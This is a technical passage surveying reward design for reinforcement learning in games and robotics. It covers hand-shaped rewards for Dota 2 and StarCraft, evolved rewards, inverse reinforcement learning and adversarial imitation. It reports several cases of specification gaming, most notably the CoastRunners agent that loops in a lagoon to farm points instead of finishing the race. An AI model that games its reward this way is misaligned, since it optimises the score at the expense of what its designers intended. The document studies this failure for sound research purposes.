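Human knowledge did enter AlphaGo by another route, since its policy started out by imitating human games. AlphaZero did without that too.

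### The reward list for Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A match takes about 20,000 decisions over 45 minutes, while a typical chess game lasts 80 moves and a game of Go 150 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

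OpenAI Five, the system that Berner and colleagues built, also learned by self-play, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. But its designers didn't rely on the result alone. They rewarded many things that players generally consider good, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
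| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | That hero |

A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, which are also rewarded, so the kill itself has a reward of −0.6 to keep the total from getting too large.

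The program subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Otherwise the two teams might find a way to play that earns them both reward without either trying to win.

Heroes also become far more powerful during a match, so events late in the game would produce most of the reward and the learner would neglect the opening. The designers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 45 minutes the factor is about 0.1, so destroying a barracks is worth 0.6 instead of 6, while winning is still worth 5.

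Finally, a setting called team spirit, τ, determines how far heroes share their rewards. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

The designers wanted τ = 1 in the end, because only the team's success matters. They started at 0.3 because a hero learns individual skills more easily when its reward depends mostly on its own actions.

Berner and colleagues describe the reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, but say that its guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero in OpenAI Five keeps the reward for gold even after losing the gold, whereas a potential-based term would take the reward back. The health term is closer to a potential, since it rewards gains in health and penalises losses.

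Most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed had refined their rewards by trial and error. The Dota team instead wrote its list of rewards at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

### Training on wins alone

OpenAI (2018) removed the shaped rewards from an earlier bot that played one hero against one opponent. With a reward only for winning or losing, the bot trained an order of magnitude slower, and its progress partly levelled off in the middle of training. It reached a skill rating of 70, about semi-professional level, compared with 90 for the best bot with a shaped reward. Mathewson reports this result in his account of the five-hero system, but it comes from the one-on-one game.

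Berner and colleagues later ran a small-scale test with five heroes. The agent rewarded only for winning or losing also needed far more experience than the agent with the shaped reward, but to their surprise it reached a rating of 155. On that scale, random play rates 0, a scripted bot about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. The agent seemed weaker than usual in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights later in the match.

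This test changed the discount rate as well as the reward. The shaped run used a time horizon of 180 seconds, which discounts a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its full value. The win-or-lose run used a horizon of one hour, which discounts the same win to about 47%. With the shorter horizon, the result would have had almost no influence on the win-or-lose agent's decisions until the last few minutes.

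So the hand-written terms saved a great deal of training, but an agent could learn to play reasonably well without them. Neither test shows whether an agent rewarded only for winning or losing would have reached championship level with enough computation. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, and if the tenfold slowdown had applied to that run, training on the same hardware would have taken more than eight years.

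One reward term disappeared after longer training made it unnecessary, at least in the two-on-two version of the game. The one-on-one bot had learned creep blocking, where a hero slows its own side's minor units by getting in their way, from a reward written for that purpose. A team member then left a two-on-two model training while he was on holiday, and it learned the trick without that reward.

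Smaller projects have used similar lists. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a research platform based on a simple strategy game, gives 10 for winning, 1 for harvesting a unit of resources and 4 for producing a combat unit. Harvesting ten units therefore earns as much as winning. The paper warns that agents may collect more reward from such activities than from winning. Its designers avoided fixing this with a much larger reward for winning because, in their experience, very large rewards can make learning worse.

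### AlphaStar's rewards from human replays

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game. AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers did not discount this reward, so a win counted fully however far away it was.

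The designers worried that the agent would never discover some strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps, which random exploration almost never achieves.

AlphaStar received extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following strategies from human games. The training program picked a recorded game and extracted the first 20 units and buildings the player constructed, in order, and a record of everything the player had at any point in the game. One pseudo-reward depended on the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's (the edit distance). The other depended on how many entries differed between the agent's record and the human's. The program switched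 on each pseudo-reward with a probability of 25%, and the agent learned a separate value function for each.

AlphaStar's shaped rewards, like the tracking rewards of legged robots, are hand-written formulas that use recordings. AlphaStar's designers relied on human play to identify strategies worth trying, while the designers of the Dota agent had to decide for themselves how much a tower or a unit of gold was worth.

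AlphaStar also began by imitating human players, and during reinforcement learning it was penalized for drifting from the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues found human data critical to good performance. The pseudo-rewards helped train the agent, but in its official matches it was free to choose its own strategy. It ranked above 99.8% of human players.

### Gran Turismo and the boat that would not finish

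Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, which beat champion players of a car-racing simulation in October 2021, shows how the list of terms in a shaped reward can grow. Mathewson quotes its designers' reasons for each kind of term. They rewarded the agent for progress around the track, which gave it useful feedback long before it could finish a good lap. They also penalized it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction.

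Rewarding progress alone wasn't enough once there were opponents. If another car was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect progress rewards, since overtaking risked a serious collision. The designers then added a reward for passing.

A reward for winning would in principle encourage overtaking, so more computation might make the passing term unnecessary. The same may not be true of sportsmanship. The designers wanted the agent to follow racing's rules of fair conduct, which are important but loosely specified. A reward only for winning would not encourage the agent to follow a rule that carries no penalty in the game. The designer has to add that preference through a reward term, a disqualification rule or a learned model of good conduct.

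OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the usual example of reward hacking in games, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

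The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a circle and hit three targets again and again, just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish the race. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally. Anthropic also uses a boat-racing example to introduce this kind of behaviour, which it calls specification gaming.

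Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had circled for a similar reason, but they had written the faulty bonus themselves. The CoastRunners score was made for human players, who already want to win the race, so it hardly matters for them that the score also allows a pointless loop.

Better training would not have fixed this, because the agent was already good at what the score rewarded. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games, which might give the agent a common-sense idea of what a race is for. (Researchers trained Atari agents on human comparisons the following year.)

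### Searching for a reward that leads to winning

Instead of guessing what a tower is worth, a designer can let a program search for the values that lead to the most wins. In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto framed this as the optimal-reward problem. The designer has a true objective F, such as the number of games won, and an agent with a fixed learning algorithm. The best reward function is then

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

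where h is the agent's whole history of behaviour while it learns from r.

The best reward r may differ from F. An agent that could work out the optimal policy for any reward would do best with F itself. A real agent has limited time and explores imperfectly, so it may win more games if it is also rewarded for collecting gold. The framework formalizes what engineers try to do when they shape a reward by hand. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), it showed that intuition isn't always enough to find a good reward.

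Testing every candidate is expensive, because each test requires training an agent. Sorg, Lewis and Singh proposed a faster method in 2010, but it worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh made the search work by gradients for agents that learn without such planning. Their agent has an extra reward r_η, called intrinsic because it belongs to the agent's learning algorithm rather than to the environment. Learning alternates between two updates:

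1. The agent changes its policy parameters from θ to θ′ to increase the sum of the game reward and r_η.
2. The program estimates how well the new policy does on the game reward alone, written J(θ′), and adjusts η to raise it.

The second update uses the chain rule:

∂J/∂η = (∂J/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂η)

The first factor is how a small change in the policy affects the game reward. The second is how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have affected the policy. Their product gives the direction in which to change η.

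*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extended the idea to rewards learned over an agent's whole lifetime of many episodes. In small proof-of-concept experiments, the learned rewards encouraged agents to explore and to use what they found. Something like curiosity emerged when it helped with the tasks. The rewards also worked for agents with different actions or a different learning algorithm, while methods that transferred a policy failed. A reward captures what to achieve rather than how to achieve it with a particular set of actions.

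### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

The largest test of this idea in the games covered here was DeepMind's *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). It trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base.

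Each agent had a table of 13 reward weights, one for each kind of event, such as picking up the flag or being tagged. A person chose the events and decided which were good and which were bad. Each weight started at a random size between 0.1 and 10.

The agents learned their policies from these internal rewards, while an evolutionary process adjusted the reward weights according to who won. Thirty agents trained at once, playing with and against each other. From time to time the program compared two agents, and if one was too weak, the program replaced its policy, reward weights and training settings with the other's. It then raised or lowered some of the copied weights and settings by 20%. Reward weights that helped agents win therefore spread through the population.

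The weights changed during training, which a fixed set chosen by an engineer could not have done. Agents started with a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag roughly doubled.

The full agents won more often than strong human players. Agents with hand-set rewards levelled off below strong humans, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. But the full agents also differed from these baselines in their network design and in being trained as a population, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the rewards.

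The experiments do include a pair of agents that differ only in this respect. Both trained in a population and had the simpler network, but one used the game's standard points and the other used evolved rewards. In a test without opponents, where two copies of an agent fetched flags together on unfamiliar maps, the agents collected these numbers of flags per match:

| Training | Reward | Flags |
|---|---|---|
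| Self-play | Standard points | 9 |
| Population | Standard points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved | 23 |
| Population, with the full network | Evolved | 37 |
| Scripted bot, no training | None | 14 |

Evolving the rewards raised the number from 14 to 23, a clear gain, but the baseline was fairly easy to beat. Jaderberg and colleagues call it hand-tuned in one place, but it used the game's default points, which were designed for a scoreboard and give 0 for every bad event, including the other team's captures. A reward that an engineer had adjusted for weeks might have done better. Fetching flags without opponents also leaves out much of the game.

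The win-only baseline also has a problem. Jaderberg and colleagues report a single discount rate of 0.99 per step, with 15 steps per second. At that rate, a win one minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its full value, so the agent could hardly connect its play in the first four minutes with the outcome. Untrained players may also rarely capture a flag, in which case most early games would be draws and give no reward. OpenAI's win-or-lose agent did learn, with a much longer horizon, so the Quake result doesn't show that the final outcome is useless as a reward in long games.

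In this system, learning set the weights, which engineers usually set by hand. Learning them didn't require demonstrations or human judgements, because the match results provided the data. People still chose the list of events and their signs, and defined what counted as winning.

### Minecraft has no winner

Minecraft players gather materials and build whatever they like, so the game has no result to use as a reward. A common research task is to obtain a diamond, which requires making a series of tools in the right order. Two well-known agents used hand-set rewards for the steps along the way. OpenAI's VPT (2022) first learned to imitate people from videos, then trained with rewards for the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. DreamerV3 (*Nature*, 2025) learned without human data and received one point for each of 12 milestones it reached in an episode.

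Both lists give the steps in the order a player would find in a guide. DreamerV3 uses the same reward for every milestone, so there was no need to decide how much an iron pickaxe is worth compared with a plank, but people still had to list the milestones.

MineCLIP, from the MineDojo project (Fan and colleagues, 2022), replaces more of this work. Mathewson reports that the team thought crafting a dense reward for every task would take too much effort. They trained MineCLIP on online Minecraft videos and the accompanying speech to estimate how well a short clip matches a written description. During reinforcement learning, the model scores the agent's recent frames against a description such as "milk a cow", and the agent receives that score as its reward. In their experiments, MineCLIP was competitive with hand-written dense rewards on some simple tasks and worse on others. The hand-written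 rewards had access to the simulator's internal state, while MineCLIP worked from images.

A reward for milking a cow can depend on what is visible within a few seconds, but getting a diamond takes thousands of steps. A clip of someone digging looks much the same whether or not the digging leads to a diamond, so it would be hard to replace the list of milestones with a model of short clips.

### Learning the algorithm while the score stays fixed

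In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) automated a different part of reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm itself. They used a neural network to determine how agents change their policies and predictions in response to experience. A population of agents learned to play Atari games this way, while an outer process adjusted the network to improve their performance. The resulting algorithm outperformed several designed by people, both on the games used to develop it and on some unfamiliar benchmarks.

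The agents also learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some of these contained information about upcoming large rewards, and others about how varied the agent's choices would soon be. Such predictions can guide learning as a value function does, but they aren't rewards.

The reward still came from changes in the game's score, and the outer process judged the algorithm by how much of that reward its agents earned. In the work of Zheng and colleagues and in Capture the Flag, by contrast, the outer process changed the reward that the agents learned from. A CoastRunners agent trained with the discovered algorithm on the game's score would still earn more by circling in the lagoon than by finishing the race.

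## How is a reward learned from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an expert to find a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns a policy. People can often demonstrate a task that they couldn't describe as a formula, so demonstrations seem a promising replacement for hand-written rewards. The earliest methods learned only the weights of a formula whose terms a person had chosen. Later methods trained a neural network directly on states and actions, but their designers still made choices that strongly affected the result.

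### Too many rewards fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the case where the expert's whole policy π is known. Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the current state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, and actions differ only in where they lead. The expert is optimal if, in every state s and for every other action a,

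Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over the possible next states s′, and V is the value function of the expert's policy. V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in R.

A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, because every policy is optimal under it. Suppose the episode in the corridor with positions 0 to 4 now goes on forever, and the expert walks right and then stays at position 4. A reward of 1 at position 4 explains this behaviour, but so does a reward of 5 at every position or a reward equal to the position number.

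Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by adding two preferences. The expert's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small:

maximise Σₛ [Q(s, π(s)) − max over a ≠ π(s) of Q(s, a)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

Limiting the size of each R(s) makes this a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But the designers assumed that the expert's alternatives were as bad as possible, and the demonstrations contain no evidence of this.

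### Matching the expert's features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced a way to imitate an expert without identifying the expert's true reward. The method assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For the robot arm, the features could be the four quantities in the hand-written formula: whether the cube is in the bin, the two distances and the squared jerk. The program would then look for the weights instead of using the engineer's values of 10, −1, −1 and −0.01.

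Under this assumption, a policy's expected return is w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

These feature expectations measure how much of each feature a policy collects over time. If the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, their returns are also equal, whatever the weights are. If the two vectors are at most ε apart and the weight vector has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

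The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, and compute those of some arbitrary first policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Train a new policy on the reward with these weights and add it to the list.
4. Stop if the margin is below ε. Otherwise return to step 2.

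In a driving simulator, this method could imitate a careful driver and also one who deliberately hit other cars.

A person still had to choose the features, and the guarantee covers only those features. If the arm's expert always keeps the cube upright but no feature measures tilt, the learner can match every feature and still tip the cube over. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that such methods generally fail to reproduce the expert unless the features are very carefully designed. In their tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, feature matching scored below a random policy. As with the evolved rewards in Capture the Flag, people wrote the list of terms and learning set their weights.

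### Maximum-entropy inference

Many different policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the most random behaviour that still matches the expert's features, since this adds the fewest assumptions. When actions have predictable effects, the probability of a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) is then

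P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. If there are three routes to a goal, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 1, the model predicts that the expert takes them 58%, 21% and 21% of the time.

The program adjusts the weights to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The gradient for each weight is simple:

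(amount of the feature in the demonstrations) − (amount the model expects)

If the expert collects more of a feature than the model predicts, the feature's weight goes up. The updates stop when the two amounts are equal, which is the same matching condition that Abbeel and Ng used.

This model also suits human demonstrators, who make mistakes, because it treats a slightly worse route as less likely rather than impossible. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles actions with random effects. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

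The main obstacle was computation. Z sums over every possible trajectory, and the original algorithm had to solve a planning problem each time it adjusted the weights. This is manageable on a road map but takes a great deal of computation for a robot with many joints.

### The helicopter

The best-known early success on real hardware was a model helicopter that flew flips, rolls and fast circular manoeuvres called funnels. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2007) fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to recordings of a human pilot's flights.

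The reward's 24 features were the squared errors in the helicopter's state, the squared control inputs, the squared changes in those inputs and the squared accumulated errors. The team intended to find the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, but the algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. They therefore followed the idea of feature matching by hand, raising or lowering the weights of the features on which the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's.

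Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, also learned the target path. Their program treated several imperfect flights as noisy attempts at one intended manoeuvre and estimated that manoeuvre from them. The helicopter could then fly some manoeuvres better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. The dynamics and the path came from the pilot's data, but engineers still chose the form of the reward, a tracking reward that penalised squared distance from the path.

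### Telling the expert from the learner

Ho and Ermon questioned whether a learner needs to recover a reward if the aim is only to act like the expert. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. They trained a neural network, called a discriminator, to find any difference it could between the learner's behavior and the expert's, whereas feature matching compares only averages of chosen features.

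The discriminator outputs D(s, a), the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round.) The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The discriminator increases this quantity by classifying correctly, and the policy decreases it by becoming harder to classify. H(π) measures the policy's randomness, and Ho and Ermon set its weight λ to zero in all tasks but one.

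Training repeats a loop, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes in similar terms:

1. The current policy acts, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains on these records and on the expert's, with labels that mark where each came from.
3. Each of the learner's steps receives the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), and reinforcement learning updates the policy to collect more of it.

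A step that the discriminator assigns a 10% chance of being the expert's earns a reward of about 0.11, rising to 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 90%. This reward is dense and needs no hand-picked features. Researchers later used similar discriminators to give simulated characters and legged robots natural-looking motion.

The main comparison was with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward and no trial and error, but its mistakes compound. A small mistake takes the robot to a state that the demonstrations don't cover, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

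Ho and Ermon tested both on simulated robots with different numbers of demonstrations. The scores below come from each task's hand-written reward, so higher is better.

| Task | Expert | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,571 | 4 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 3,571 | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4 | −494 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
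| Ant | 4,228 | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 9,575 | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 9,575 | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | −4.1 | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher | −4.1 | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

With few demonstrations, adversarial imitation performed far better than behavioral cloning on every walking or running robot. Cloning closed much of the gap on most of these robots as the number of demonstrations grew. Cloning performed better than adversarial imitation on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target.

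The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage, though, because Ho and Ermon thinned each demonstration to about 50 state-action pairs to make the task harder. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) kept only every twentieth step of theirs, and report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive when it gets the full recordings. Ho and Ermon's scores are also noisy. On another task, Walker, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,263 with 18.

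Adversarial imitation needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Each training run took 25 million simulator steps on HalfCheetah and 75 million on Humanoid, while cloning took no simulator steps. A physical robot that acts 20 times a second would need about two weeks without a break to take 25 million steps.

The experts were programs trained with the hand-written rewards. The experiments showed that a discriminator could replace these rewards once an expert existed, but training the expert had required the rewards.

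### Separating the reward from its shaping

The discriminator supplies the reward during training, but it isn't much use afterwards. If imitation succeeds perfectly, the discriminator can't distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrations, so it outputs 0.5 everywhere and gives every action the same reward. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count the method as inverse reinforcement learning.

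Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a usable reward remains. They gave it the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but now this requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability. In the maximum-entropy model, f is then the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than what the expert gets on average from that state.

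An advantage is a poor reward to take to a new environment, because it scores actions by how well they worked in the old one. Suppose the corridor agent learns from an advantage that gives 0 for the command "right" and about −0.17 for the command "left" at position 2. If someone then reverses the motor wires, "right" moves the agent left, but an agent retrained on this reward will still choose "right" and move away from the goal. If it instead received a reward of 1 for reaching position 4, it would learn to choose "left".

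Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can capture guidance about how to reach the goal, while g represents the goal itself. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic with sufficiently connected states, it can be proved that g recovers the true reward and h recovers the optimal value function V*, each up to a constant. V* is the ideal potential in shaping theory. After training, the experimenters keep g and discard h.

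The first test used small random worlds with 16 states. When g depended only on the state, the method recovered the true reward, and a new policy trained on that reward performed optimally after the dynamics changed. When g could also depend on the action, the new policy did only slightly better than a random one after the change.

In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the experimenters moved a wall and blocked the old route. Only the state-only reward consistently led it to the goal. Finally, the experimenters learned a reward from a four-legged Ant that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −43 at best for an earlier inverse-reinforcement-learning method.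 A policy from Ho and Ermon's method scored −59, but it got no further training on the damaged robot, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the rewards.

The learned reward captured something about moving forwards but was clearly worse than the formula it was meant to recover. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused these environments and likewise found that a learned reward could train new policies without new demonstrations.

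Restricting g to states lowered performance on ordinary imitation of HalfCheetah in an unchanged environment, where the state-only version scored 892 and the version with access to actions scored 1,840. This may be because such benchmarks penalise control effort, and a state-only reward can't represent a penalty on actions. The same limit would apply to the arm's jerk penalty unless the state included recent motion. Portable rewards of this kind are therefore better suited to replacing goal terms than regularisation terms.

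### What demonstrations cannot determine

Even unlimited demonstrations would leave some ambiguity about the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what would remain unknown.

An optimal expert reveals only which actions are best. An expert who makes random mistakes can also reveal how much worse the other actions are, because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. But the learner has to know how the frequency of a mistake depends on the reward it loses, and real people may not fit the assumed pattern.

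Even with the right model of the expert's mistakes, two kinds of change to the reward don't affect the expert's policy. One is potential-based shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing the average. Suppose an arm throws a cube, and it lands in the bin half the time and on the floor the other half. A reward of 1 for the bin and 0 for the floor averages 0.5 per throw, and so does a reward of 0 for the bin and 1 for the floor. If the reward can be different for every transition, we can't tell these two rewards apart by watching the expert make this throw.

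In the original environment this does no harm, because both rewards lead to the same policy. But if the arm gets a better gripper and every throw lands in the bin, one reward gives 1 per throw and the other gives 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove a very general version of this. For any choice of expected rewards for the state-action pairs whose effects have changed, some reward function fits the old demonstrations as well as the true one and yields exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. Slightly wrong physics in a simulator can be enough of a change, so the theorem matters to anyone who learns a reward in simulation and uses it to train a real robot.

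The theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the true reward depends only on the current state. The demonstrations can't confirm this assumption, and it is false for many hand-written robot rewards.

Recordings of an optimal expert barely constrain the reward in states the expert never visits. If the expert never drops a cube, the recordings can show that dropping it is worse than what the expert did, but not how much worse. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations in several environments to reduce this ambiguity.

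### Design choices inside the learned reward

Fu and colleagues' result also determines the reward only up to a constant. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best in a task that never ends, but it can when episodes can end early, because it changes the value of continuing. Suppose every step in the original corridor, which ends at position 4 and has γ = 0.9, earns an extra c. From position 2, going straight to the goal returns 0.9 + 1.9c and walking back and forth forever returns 10c, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal once c exceeds about 0.11.

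Kostrikov and colleagues found that discriminator rewards contain a bias of this kind, which depends on the formula that turns D into a reward:

| Formula | Sign | Effect when episodes can end early |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | Bonus for keeping the episode going |
| log D | Always negative | Penalty for every step |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Often a penalty early in training, when the learner is easy to recognise |

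They give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before it finishes. An ideal discriminator gives the step from state 1 to state 2 a value of 1/2, because it makes up half of the steps in both trajectories. The final step makes up half of the expert's trajectory and a quarter of the learner's, so its value is 2/3. The step back gets 0. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns about 1.78 and the learner's about 2.44. The learner earns more by not copying the expert because it is rewarded twice for the step from state 1 to state 2 and not penalized for going back, much as the bicycle was when it rode in circles.

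The positive formula helps on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so that every step earned the same reward. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached a score of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's and better than cloning. Some of the apparent success of imitation on this task may therefore come from combining a positive reward with a rule that ends the episode at a fall, which together act as a hand-written bonus for staying upright.

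The same formula failed completely on a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. To choose the right sign for the reward, the designer must know whether the task calls for lasting longer or finishing sooner, which is the kind of knowledge the demonstrations were supposed to supply.

Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by adding an extra state, which the agent enters when an episode finishes and never leaves, and learning a reward for it. The discriminator scores this state like any other, so if experts finish quickly, it scores the state as expert-like and the agent earns reward for being there. With this change, the arm learned to reach the block. The researchers also reused old experience during training, which cut the amount of practice needed by a factor of about ten on average.

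In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of more than 50 such choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. The extra state for finished episodes was crucial wherever episodes could vary in length. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm, but the same rescaling could help on one task and hurt on another.

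Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy helped very little in most environments, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The cloned policy started well but quickly got worse, because its first updates came from an untrained discriminator and value function.

The best reward formula and discriminator inputs also depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained programs or people. With demonstrations from programs, log D − log(1 − D) worked best, and on most tasks it helped to give the discriminator the actions as well as the states. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) worked best, and it was better to leave out the actions. People pause to think, for example, and a discriminator may treat such habits as part of the skill. Only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had human demonstrations, so these preferences may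 not hold on other tasks. But most earlier work had tested only on demonstrations from programs, and its conclusions may not carry over to human demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues ranked all of these options by the return they achieved under each task's hand-written reward. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a team that uses demonstrations because it can't write a reward would have to tune by defining a success test or judging the behaviour by eye.

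### Doing without a reward

Behavioural cloning avoids these problems because it has no reward to infer. Given recorded pairs of states and actions, it adjusts the policy to maximise

Σ log π(a|s)

Cloning removes the whole hand-written reward formula, including the success term, and doesn't replace it with a reward model. Its growing use in robotics is therefore evidence against the need for hand-written rewards, but not evidence that learned rewards have replaced them.

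Robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on data from many tasks and often many robots, rely heavily on this approach. Two examples from 2025 are Physical Intelligence's *π0.5*, which controls mobile robots that tidy kitchens and bedrooms, and NVIDIA's *GR00T N1*, which controls humanoids. Both learn mainly by reproducing recorded actions, which requires no reward function. *GR00T N1* also trains on human videos, which contain no robot commands, so a separate model first infers action labels for them.

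Ho and Ermon's evidence against cloning may not apply today, because the conditions are very different. Their cloned policies learned from at most 240 thinned-out recordings, and often from 25 or fewer, while foundation models learn from large collections of full recordings. Many of these models also predict a short sequence of actions at a time, which leaves fewer decisions at which an error can compound. Collecting more demonstrations is often easier than letting a physical robot practise for millions of steps, especially if someone has to reset the scene after every failure.

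However, cloning's objective doesn't measure success. It penalizes an error of a given size equally whether the gripper is moving through empty space or closing on the cube. A cloned arm that drops one cube in ten can't learn from those drops by practising, because nothing in its training identifies them as failures. To improve from its own experience, it needs some signal of which attempts went better. Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning to its cloned policies in *π\*0.6* (2025) so that they could improve this way.

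## How is a reward learned from preference comparisons?

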